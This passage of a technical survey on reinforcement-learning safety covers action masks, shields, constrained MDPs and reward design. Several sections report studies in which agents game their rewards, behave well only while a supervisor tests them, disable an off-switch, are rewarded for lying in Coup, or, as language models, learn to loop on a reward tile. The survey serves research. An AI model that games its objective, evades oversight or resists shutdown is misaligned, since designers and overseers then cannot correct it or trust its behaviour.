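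Reboul and colleagues consider penalties a fundamentally flawed way to learn a mask. In their model, an action's validity is deterministic, so one failed attempt is enough to show that the action is invalid. An agent that learns from penalties mixes this certain information with noisy rewards and may have to fail many times. However, their own results depend on the exact score. A structural simulation might report how far a beam exceeds its load limit, but many environments reveal only that an action failed.

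In other tasks, the designer knows the rules, but the program can't determine which of them apply because it receives only an image. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) uses Sudoku with handwritten digits as an example. The designer supplies a precondition for each action (for example, a 1 may go into a cell only if its row and column contain no other 1) and constraints on the board itself (for example, no cell can hold two numbers). A neural network estimates from the image how likely each possible board is, and a logical circuit assigns zero probability to boards that violate the constraints. The program then checks every precondition against the most likely board and masks the actions whose preconditions fail.

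The network learns only from whether each move broke a rule, so nobody has to label the digits. Because the preconditions connect actions, one mistake can teach the agent about several actions. In one test, Han and colleagues trained on a single bad move. Their method lowered the probability of four related actions, while PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty for violations during training, lowered the probability of only one.

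On 5 × 5 boards with handwritten digits, Han and colleagues' masked agent broke a rule in 2.5% of episodes and had a final reward of 0.8. Ordinary PPO and PPO-Lagrangian broke a rule in every episode, with rewards of −2.2 and −2.5. The comparison favours the masked agent because the other two methods did not receive the preconditions. The masked agent also broke more rules early in training, before the network had learned to read the board, so the method doesn't suit tasks where a single violation is unacceptable. Han and colleagues leave wrong or unknown rules to future work.

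### Masks for continuous actions

A robot's action may be a torque or a steering angle, which can take any value in a range, so there is no list of logits to mask. In *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024), Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues assume that the designer can compute a set of relevant actions for each state. The set must be convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Stolz and colleagues propose three ways to keep the agent's actions inside this set.

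The ray mask shrinks the full range of actions towards the centre of the relevant set, c. It replaces an action a with

a′ = c + (d_rel / d_all) · (a − c),

where d_rel and d_all are the distances from c, in the direction of a, to the edge of the relevant set and to the edge of the full range. Suppose a throttle runs from −1 to 1 and the relevant values are 0 to 0.5, so c = 0.25. An action of 1 becomes 0.5 and an action of −1 becomes 0. An action of 0.4 becomes 0.3, although 0.4 was already relevant. The mapping doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so the algorithm can use the ordinary gradient for the original action, a.

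With the generator mask, the agent chooses a point in a cube, and a linear function maps the cube onto the relevant set. The mask works for zonotopes, which are the shapes that such a function can produce from a cube. It is useful when the limits on different parts of an action depend on each other, as with the rotors of a drone.

The distributional mask is closest to the discrete one. It sets the probability density outside the relevant set to zero and rescales the rest. Its exact gradient includes a term for the rescaling. Stolz and colleagues leave this term out because it is too hard to compute for zonotopes. Dropping the same term in the discrete case gives naive masking.

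Stolz and colleagues tested all three masks with PPO on four simulated control tasks: reaching a target without hitting an obstacle, flying a drone in two dimensions, flying one in three, and walking on two legs with a limited power supply. With each mask, PPO learned faster and reached a higher final reward than it did without one. They chose these tasks because they could compute the relevant actions, which is often difficult. For the drones, they first needed a region of states that the drone can always stay within, and the relevant actions were those that kept it there.

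## Forbidden actions as a way to state part of the objective

The drones' masks removed actions that the drones could have carried out, so the masks became part of the objective. Designers mask such actions because they are unsafe, like stepping towards a cliff, or merely unwanted, like vacuuming while the owner is asleep. These actions may earn reward, so masking them can change which policy is best. Masking impossible actions leaves the optimal policies unchanged, unless the agent could use a failed attempt to wait.

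### The same reward over fewer actions

A masked problem is itself an MDP, with fewer actions available in some states and everything else unchanged. Its optimal values satisfy

V(s) = max over permitted actions a of E[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The agent optimises the same reward as before over the actions that remain, and the usual convergence proofs still apply.

With a mask, the designer also doesn't have to set a trade-off, such as how many cans a rescue is worth, but the agent can't take the forbidden action even when it would be worth it.

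### A corridor with a pit

Suppose cell 0 of the corridor is a pit, and falling into it ends the episode with no reward. The floor is slippery, so with probability 0.1 a step left moves the agent two cells instead of one. Cell 1 contains a coin that gives a reward of 1 the first time the agent enters the cell. As before, the agent starts in cell 2, reaching cell 4 gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9.

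A rule against stepping into the pit forbids "left" only in cell 1. The agent can still fall, because when it steps left from cell 2, it slides into the pit one time in ten. A shield is a mask computed from a model of the environment so that the permitted actions preserve a stated safety property. Here the shield forbids "left" in both cell 1 and cell 2. It allows "left" in cell 3, because the agent then lands in cell 2 or cell 1 and can walk right from either.

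| Restriction | Best policy from cell 2 | Return | Chance of falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Left for the coin, then right | 1.556 | 10% |
| No "left" in cell 1 | The same | 1.556 | 10% |
| At most 0.1 expected falls | The same | 1.556 | 10% |
| At most 0.05 expected falls | Left in half of episodes, otherwise right | 1.228 | 5% |
| Shield | Right | 0.9 | 0% |

The simple rule has no effect on the best policy, because it only forbids a step that the agent had no reason to take.

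If falling carried a penalty of 10 instead of being prevented by the shield, the agent would leave a coin worth 1 but go after one worth 1.5. The shield forbids "left" in cell 2 whatever the coin is worth. With a coin worth 3, the shielded agent does best by stepping back and forth between cells 2 and 3 until a slide carries it from cell 3 to cell 1, which looks odd but is safe.

### How to compute a shield

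*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from a property written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the water level is always above zero". The method also requires an abstraction, a simplified model that includes everything the real environment might do. A program combines the two into a game in which the agent chooses actions and the environment, treated as an opponent trying to violate the property, chooses what happens next.

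The program then looks for the states from which the agent can stay safe forever. In the corridor, it starts with cells 1 to 4. It removes any cell in which every action might lead outside this set, and repeats the check until nothing changes. Here it removes nothing, because the agent can always step right. The shield then forbids every action that might lead out of the set. The probabilities don't matter, so it would forbid "left" in cell 2 even if the agent slid only once in a million steps.

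The main example is a tank that holds 100 litres of water. With the valve open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, while between 0 and 1 litres flow out. To protect the valve, each setting has to last at least three seconds. The designer states that the tank must never be full or empty. The program, not the designer, then calculates that the valve must not open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could fill it.

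Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield forbids an action only when, according to the abstraction, the environment could then force a violation. The shield can mask unsafe actions before the agent chooses, or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one afterward. Replacement also works for an agent that has finished training.

In a driving simulation, an ordinary agent was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations without changing the score. In a grid world, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions didn't reach the best score. Penalties could also hinder the learning of shielded agents. On a larger grid, only the version that ranked three actions for the shield to choose from and received no penalty for corrections found the best path.

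The choice of action to replace a forbidden one matters too. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) point out that shields often substitute a random safe action or a fixed fallback, without regard to later reward. Their shield simulates safe actions a few steps ahead and uses the results to choose among them. In their grid worlds, even a short simulation could be enough to find the best path.

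### What a shield needs

A shield can allow unsafe actions if its model is wrong. Suppose the designer doesn't know the floor is slippery and estimates the chance of a slide from 20 steps to the left. There is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that the agent doesn't slide on any of them. The estimate is then zero, and a shield built on it allows "left" in cell 2.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows in experiments that shields built on such single estimates can be unsafe. It proposes a shield that accounts for the uncertainty in the data. This shield is safe with high confidence, and its restrictions loosen as more data arrives. In the corridor, 20 steps without a slide are still consistent with a slide probability of up to 14% at 95% confidence, so the shield would still treat cell 2 as risky.

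When a simulator is available, the designer may need to do little work to get the model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates the model directly from a grid-world program. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues run an Atari game's emulator a limited number of steps ahead to check what an action might lead to. Without a simulator, somebody has to build the model. Alshiekh and colleagues consider a model unavoidable if the safe actions depend on the state, because without one there is no way to know which actions to allow.

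The designer also has to write the property down. Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 42 properties describing safe behaviour in 31 Atari games, and found that the best available agents violated most of them. The agents could score highly without behaving safely. The shield made them safer overall, but only in the ways the 42 properties describe.

### Limits on expected cost

A constrained MDP states the same kind of wish in a softer form. Alongside the reward, the designer defines a cost, c, and asks for the policy that maximises expected return subject to

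E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d.

In the corridor, falling into the pit has a cost of 1. A limit of d = 0.1 allows the agent to fall in one episode out of ten, which is how often the unrestricted agent falls. A shield that forbids every step with a risk of falling prevents all falls.

With d = 0.05, the best policy goes left at random in half of all episodes. A fixed penalty can't reproduce this, because going left is always better if the penalty is below 6.56 and going right is always better if it is above. The usual training method therefore adjusts the penalty, raising it while the agent exceeds the limit. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (2020) notes that such a method ensures safety only once it converges to a solution, not during learning. The agent may fall into the pit many times before then.

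A limit on expected cost may not limit the chance of an accident. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger. If the designer limits average consumption to the battery's capacity, the car may still run out of charge on half of its trips. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a stricter constraint, which requires the total cost to stay within the limit with probability 1.

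A limit on expected cost can also limit the probability of a violation, if the cost is chosen suitably. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an episode with T + 1 states and a permitted probability of violation, δ. Each unsafe state costs 1 − δ/(T + 1), and each safe state costs −δ/(T + 1), so the undiscounted total is the number of unsafe states visited minus δ. If the expected total is at most zero, the agent visits at most δ unsafe states on average, so the probability that it visits any is also at most δ.

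The converse is false, because an agent can keep its chance of a violation below δ and still visit more than δ unsafe states per episode on average. If δ is 0.1 and the agent enters an unsafe region in one episode out of twenty, staying for four steps each time, its chance of a violation is 0.05 but it visits an average of 0.2 unsafe states per episode, which is over the limit.

A mask or shield expresses the designer's intent better when a single violation is unacceptable and the designer can predict which actions might cause one. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) mentions planetary exploration and healthcare as fields where researchers want a constraint to hold at every step, even during learning. A constrained MDP is better suited to budgets and tolerable failure rates. For example, no single kilometre drains the car's battery, so there is no obvious action to forbid.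 If the state includes the remaining charge, a shield could still enforce the budget by forbidding any road from which the car might not reach a charger.

Sometimes no policy is completely safe. If every step in the corridor, in either direction, had some chance of ending in the pit, a strict shield would block every action. A shield can instead allow actions whose risk is below a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* tested thresholds of 1% and 0.1% in a grid world where the agent can slip into lava. Both shielded agents soon earned high rewards with few violations, while the unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. However, small risks accumulate over many steps, so an agent that takes ten steps with a 1% risk each has a total risk of almost 10%.

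### Acts and outcomes

The main weakness of a mask is that it forbids actions, while the designer usually cares about results. The simple rule in the corridor forbade stepping into the pit, but the agent could still fall in by taking a permitted step. The same problem can occur without a slippery floor. Suppose the owner of the household robot forbids it to put the letter in the bin. The robot can still pick up the newspaper with the letter inside and put that in the bin, because neither action is forbidden.

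The standard reply is to write the rule about outcomes and use a shield to work out which actions to forbid. For example, the owner writes that the letter must never be in the bin. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a cliff. A rule that forbids only the action of driving over the edge takes effect too late, because by then the car can't stop. A shield makes the car slow down long before that, even though nobody listed "driving fast 50 metres from the cliff" as a forbidden action.

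This reply makes the designer's job harder in other ways. The shield needs a model that predicts where the letter will end up, and sensors that can locate it. If the robot can't tell whether a newspaper contains a letter, the shield has to forbid throwing away any newspaper. If the robot leaves the newspaper by the door, a visitor might throw it away. A shield that treats the visitor as an opponent therefore has to forbid leaving it there too, and may end up forbidding the robot to tidy at all.

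The rule also remains a list of results the designer has named. Stating it over outcomes rules out every action that the model can predict will lead to one of those results, but it doesn't help with results that nobody thought of. For example, a rule against letters ending up in the bin still allows the agent to shred them. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation were attempts to cover such unlisted results, but they also penalise harmless changes.

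### When something else overrides the agent

With a mask, the agent knows which actions are available before it chooses. A person with a stop button, or a shield placed after the agent, changes the action after the agent has chosen it. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that what the agent learns from such changes depends on its learning algorithm.

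They compared four algorithms. Q-learning values the next state by its best action, whether or not a supervisor would allow it. Sarsa instead uses an action chosen by the current policy, and they tested two versions. "Virtual" Sarsa uses the action the policy would have chosen, and "empirical" Sarsa uses the action carried out after any override. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those that earn the most reward.

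In one experiment, the agent could do a task in a simulation or in reality. In the simulation, doing it properly paid 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward paid 1. In reality, these paid 2 and 3. Before the agent acted in reality, a supervisor tested its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task, for a reward of −3. These are the policies that the algorithms learned in all 100 training runs:

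| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Does the task | Exploits | 3 |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned the policy that would be best without a supervisor. Empirical Sarsa accounted for future overrides, but not an override of its current action, so it avoided the place where it would be stopped. The evolution strategy behaved well only during the test. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable here, despite their low reward, because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor.

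Ignoring overrides isn't always desirable. In another test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. The two algorithms that ignored overrides drank the whisky but left the switch alone when tested with an off-switch, while the other two avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. The designer can get the right behaviour in both tests by treating the whisky's effect as part of the environment and recording the action the agent chose, not the one it carried out.

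An agent whose Q-values don't account for a shield can also waste steps. Suppose an agent learned its Q-values in the corridor, with a coin worth 1, before the designer added a shield that replaces "left" with "right" in cell 2. In cell 3, its Q-value for "left" is 1.43, because it expects to go on to the coin, and its Q-value for "right" is only 1. It steps left to cell 2, the shield sends it back, and this repeats until it happens to slide past cell 2. Its return is 0.57, compared with 0.9 for walking straight to the goal. If the learning algorithm had applied the mask, the agent would have learned the correct value for cell 2.

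The theoretical results assume that the agent takes every action in every state infinitely often. A strict shield prevents this, so the Q-value of a forbidden action may stay at its initial value. The experiments used small problems and did not include policy gradient methods such as PPO.

### Masks that carry human judgement

A mask can also express what experienced people consider sensible. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues tested this with PPO on three business problems in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025). They hoped managers would trust a system more if it followed familiar rules, but they measured only performance.

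In a car factory's paint shop, an agent reordered cars in storage lanes so that the painters changed colour less often. One mask removed impossible moves. Two others enforced moves that are provably optimal when available, such as retrieving a car whose colour matches the current paint. A fourth enforced a plausible rule of thumb, storing each car behind one of the same colour. The agent with all four masks needed about half as many colour changes as the agent with none when there were eight lanes of eight places, but the masks made almost no difference with two lanes of two places.

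The second problem was to keep a company's electricity use below a limit by switching off the air conditioning at most three times a day. The agent found out only at the end of the day whether it had succeeded, and without a mask it never learned to succeed. Stappert and colleagues then let it switch off the air conditioning only when forecast consumption was above a threshold. With perfect forecasts, thresholds up to 0.6 didn't help, but the agent succeeded on 56% of days with a threshold of 0.8 and every time with thresholds of 1.0 and 1.2. The limit was 1.24, so a useful mask had to contain a good part of the solution. They also used the same daily consumption curve throughout.

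The third problem, ordering stock, shows what an over-restrictive mask costs. A standard rule says how much to order to bring the stock and outstanding orders up to a fixed level. One mask kept the agent within 10 units of that amount, and another prevented it from ordering less. Keeping a unit in stock cost 1 per period, and a lost sale cost either 1 or 4. These are the average costs, so lower is better:

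| Cost of a lost sale | Delivery time | No mask | Within 10 units | At least the rule's amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | 2.112 | 2.186 | 2.198 |
| 1 | Random | 3.266 | 3.560 | 3.791 |
| 4 | Fixed | 5.330 | 5.058 | 5.155 |
| 4 | Random | 8.311 | 7.933 | 8.105 |

The standard rule approaches the best policy as lost sales become very expensive. The masks raised costs by 4% to 16% when lost sales were cheap and lowered costs by 2% to 5% when they were more expensive. The smaller differences may be due to chance, since each figure seems to come from a single trained policy.

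In the stock problem, the company wanted low costs, and the ordering rule was only advice on how to achieve them. The mask made that advice a requirement, so the agent had to follow it even where it was wrong. If the designer had put the same advice into a potential, the agent could have learned to disregard it. The risk is the same for advice from any source, including a language model, as in the system that Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks*.

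### Masking parts of the reward

Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, apply the idea of a mask to components of the reward instead of actions. They split the reward into several parts, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each. It then picks the action with the highest weighted sum,

m₁Q₁(s, a) + m₂Q₂(s, a) + …

A weight of 1 includes a component, 0 ignores it, and a negative weight turns it into a penalty. The designer can change the weights without retraining the agent.

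One experiment varied the reward for lying in Coup, a card game in which players have hidden cards and may claim to hold cards they don't have. The reward function had four components, which rewarded winning, successful lies, successful challenges to other players' lies, and tricking others into a mistaken challenge. An agent was trained with a weight of 1 on winning and 0 on the rest, and then the weight on lying was varied over 5,000 games for each setting. With negative weights, lying fell to almost nothing and the agent won nearly as often as before. With a weight of 1, up to 70% of its actions were lies and it won less often.

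Strategy masking can make an action less attractive to the agent but, despite its name, does not forbid it. Suppose that a lie has a Q-value of 6 for winning and 1 for lying, while an honest move has 4 and 0. With a weight of −1 on lying, the lie still scores higher, by 5 to 4. The agent prefers the honest move only if the weight is below −2, so the designer again has to decide how much lying should count against winning. The lying component also counts only lies that succeed, so a negative weight does less to discourage a lie that other players will probably catch.

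Changing the weights after training causes a problem similar to the one with the agent that ignored the shield. The Q-values for winning are still estimates for an agent that plays later turns as it did in training, including any lies. In Coup this seems to have done little harm. Keane and colleagues note that their method works only for agents that choose actions by Q-value, and that lies in Coup are easy to identify because the program knows every player's cards. For a language model, the designer would first need a way to detect false statements and decide how much reward to attach to them.

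## How added rewards and restrictions are gamed

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game, players score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned from this score and stopped racing. It circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets and timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

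OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Krakovna and colleagues, writing for DeepMind (2020), treat the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based, as happened with the bicycle. "Shaping reward" describes the targets well for a human player, who already wants to win and collects points on the way. The agent had no separate goal of winning, and the game did not directly reward progress around the course, so the reward from the targets was its whole objective.

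Making the targets potential-based would therefore not have been enough, and the designer would also need to add a reward for finishing. If the potential were the boat's progress along the course, and there were no discounting, a circle in the lagoon would earn nothing in total. A finished race would also earn nothing, because the potential has to return to zero at the end.

### When a proxy can be gamed

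Skalse and colleagues ask when such a failure is possible at all. Let J_proxy and J_true be a policy's expected returns under the proxy and true rewards. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

In the boat race, π finishes the course and π′ circles in the lagoon.

Their main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is harmless if the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. Any plan with a higher proxy return cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, which makes up for a dirty kitchen. If the proxy omits the bedroom too, it is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it is worth 1 and they are worth 2.

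Suppose the robot can also act at random. If it cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, its proxy and true returns are both 0.5. If it always cleans only the kitchen, its proxy return is 0 and its true return is 1, so the proxy that omits only the kitchen is now hackable as well.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment, two rewards are hackable over the set of all stochastic policies unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of its visit counts, which are the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. Unless one of these exceptions holds, some small change in the visit counts raises one return and lowers the other, and an agent that can freely adjust its action probabilities can make that change.

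With a finite set of policies, the agent can only jump from one policy to another, and there may be no jump that raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, though the designer still has to find that proxy. If the kitchen is really worth 2 and the other two rooms 1 and 1.5, a proxy of 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone.

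Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because the agent can still adjust its policy slightly in every direction. Potential-based shaping passes the test with respect to the base reward, since it never changes how policies rank.

The theorem is about what is possible, and Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict. For example, a robot that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes would have a low proxy return and a high true return. This possibility makes the rewards hackable under their definition, although no robot will discover how to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

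Laidlaw and colleagues propose a looser definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, which excludes rewards nobody would call a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Reward hacking occurs when the policy that maximizes the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that its method avoids hackable rewards. The definition misses cases where an agent exploits a loophole but still does better than a poor reference policy.

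### Whether a mask helps

Skalse and colleagues conclude that to prevent reward hacking, designers have to limit either the possible policies or the optimisation. A mask limits the policies, but their theorem usually still applies, because the masked problem is also an MDP and the agent can mix the permitted actions in any proportion.

However, the true and proxy rewards now only have to agree about the policies that remain. Suppose the proxy omits the kitchen and a mask stops the robot from skipping it. Every remaining policy, random or not, has a true return exactly 1 above its proxy return, so the robot can't game the proxy. If the proxy also omits the bedroom, the same mask isn't enough, because cleaning the attic half the time still has a higher proxy return than always cleaning the bedroom.

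A mask therefore prevents gaming only if it removes every choice on which the rewards differ, and a designer who could list those choices could probably correct the reward. But a mask can still make gaming less harmful. If the boat couldn't turn back, it might go slightly out of its way to hit a target, but it would lose a few seconds instead of the race.

### Stronger agents and lower true rewards

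Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how often gaming occurs and whether it worsens as agents become more capable. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulations and trained neural networks whose sizes varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell in larger networks | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
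| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | no | no |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | yes | yes |
| Pandemic | Gives health too little weight | no | no |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | yes | yes |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | Gives smooth movement too little weight | no | no |
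| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | no | no |
| Blood glucose | Health risk instead of cost | yes | no |

In one traffic simulation, a neural network controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. Small networks merged these cars into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped their cars on the slip road. Average speed rose because most cars were already on the motorway and no longer had to make room, but the people in the stopped cars made no progress. This behaviour was hard to predict from the smaller networks' results.

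Training time and precision of control mattered as well as network size. In Riverraid, longer training eventually lowered the true reward, although larger networks had not. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. Most of the proxies checked correlated positively with the true reward, even in agents that gamed them.

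Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by measuring how much their actions differed from a trusted policy's. Each of their detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

Two of the five failures depend on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both infections and average restrictions low, but the true reward also included a political penalty for acting before people could see the danger. In the glucose simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin. This counted as a failure because the true reward was the cost of treatment, though many patients would prefer that result. Laidlaw and colleagues' glucose test used cost as the proxy instead.

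Later work has found that performance does not always drop sharply. Gao and colleagues' language models declined smoothly, and Laidlaw and colleagues' agents outperformed their reference policies in traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations when trained with the best penalty weights they found.

### How experts write rewards

Pan and colleagues wrote their flawed proxies on purpose. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The paper then studies the effects of this practice in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its task is to avoid being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. A reward function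 consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents did at the true task during training, then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked them again. They compared the rankings with a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The measure was 0.07 when they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05. Some disagreement between discount factors is unsurprising, because the discount factor can change which policy is best, as it did in the pocket behind the wall. The learning-rate result is stronger evidence that a reward function can suit one learner and not another, because the learning rate doesn't affect which policy is best.

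Comparisons of four algorithms on 107 reward functions gave values between −0.08 and 0.25. With one of these functions, agents were not hungry for about 139,000 of a million steps under one algorithm and about 15,000 under another.

Next, 30 experts each had an hour to choose a reward function and an algorithm. All but one shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn directly from the true score. The submitted reward functions had the right optimal policy 83% of the time when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% of the time when they were in opposite corners.

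One participant gave the agent a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty and 1 for being neither. When the food and water were in opposite corners, the best policy under this reward function was to stay at the water and keep drinking. The food could be nine steps away, and with a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, the agent had only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of reaching it before becoming thirsty again. When the food was three steps away, the chance was 73%, and the same reward function worked. The participant had remarked during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea.

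Most experts (83%) chose the reward values by judging how good each state was compared with the others. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The boat race involves the same mistake, since hitting a target once is good, but the rewards add up when the boat keeps hitting targets.

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 experts (68%) fitted their reward function too closely to their chosen algorithm or settings. Their test was fairly loose. They retrained agents with three standard algorithms and counted an expert as overfitting if, under any of the three, any reward function the expert had tried and rejected did much better than the final one.

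### Treating the written reward as evidence

If experts often write the wrong reward, the agent could treat the written reward as evidence of what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a designer tests rewards in a training environment and picks one that leads to good behaviour there. The chosen reward then gives little information about what the designer wants in situations that the training environment didn't contain.

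In their model, a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let w* be the true weights, w̃ the weights the designer wrote, and φ the features of a run. The probability that the designer writes w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ]),

where the average covers the runs of an agent that optimises w̃ in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The agent uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from w̃ to a probability for each possible w*.

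Suppose the training environment has only grass and dirt, and the agent later encounters lava. The designer never mentioned lava, so its written weight is 0. But weights of −10, 0 and 10 would all have produced the same behaviour in training, so the written reward doesn't show which one the designer intended. If the agent considers all three equally likely, their average is 0, and maximising expected reward would lead it to cross the lava to save a few steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the agent plan for the worst of the likely weights, so it goes around the lava.

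In gridworld tests, agents using inverse reward design entered lava less often than agents that took the written reward literally, even when they had no lava feature and had to work from raw observations. Both kinds of agent did worse when the reward relied on a program that classified terrain. The program could mistake lava for the target, which led the literal agents astray. The inverse reward design agents had to infer the true reward from behaviour planned on already classified terrain, which made the inference harder.

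The agent's caution would also make it avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold. The method also requires a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the true reward, and a planning problem simple enough to solve many times.

The assumption about the designer is harder to defend. In Booth and colleagues' study, 17% of the experts submitted a reward that failed even in the easy layouts. Booth and colleagues still see their results as support for inverse reward design, because many experts wrote rewards that worked in some layouts and not in others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use a simple model of designers' errors, while many of the experts made the same mistake of judging states one at a time. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the assumption that the written reward works in the training environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*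 (2018) makes the designer's job easier by letting them write a separate reward for each of several environments and combining the rewards as evidence, but each reward still has to work in the environment it was written for.

The boat race violates the assumption that the reward produces good behavior in training, because the agent trained on a course that included the lagoon. Under inverse reward design, the circling would count as evidence that the designer wanted it. The method is suited to loopholes that first appear after training, when the designer has already seen the agent behave well.

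### Language models in the gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is a set of small test environments, some of which have a visible reward for the agent and a hidden score for what the designer wants. Two standard learning algorithms did well on the visible reward and poorly on the hidden score. Çağatan and Zhao converted the environments to text and tested language models on them in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (June 2026).

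In one environment, a short path crosses a tile that brings a penalty only while a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always counts it. Another is a boat race on a small circuit, where the agent earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction and can collect it by stepping on and off a single tile. The hidden score measures progress around the circuit. The first four models in this table had no training on the tasks, while Çağatan and Zhao trained the last one on the visible reward:

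| Model | Supervisor: visible | Supervisor: hidden | Boat race: visible | Boat race: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 | 0.4 | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 | 5.4 | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 | 12.3 | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, before training | −62.5 | −62.5 | −35.2 | −28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, after training | about 40 | about 25 | about 22 | about 0 |

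The untrained models' behaviour is weak evidence of specification gaming, although Çağatan and Zhao describe it that way. The prompts showed the grid and the possible moves but did not explain the goal or the reward. The models also took the short path whether or not the supervisor was there, so they were not exploiting its absence. In a test with an off-switch, one model got a high hidden score because it mistook the interruption tile for something to collect.

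The trained models are better evidence because they had no such gap between the two scores beforehand. Models of every size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters learned to keep stepping on and off one arrow tile. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a lack of exploration, because the models found the loop at once and never tried a full lap. But the reward must also be part of the cause. The untrained model that completed laps earned a visible reward of 24.1, only about 2 more than the loop, so the reward would have favored laps only slightly even if a model had tried both.

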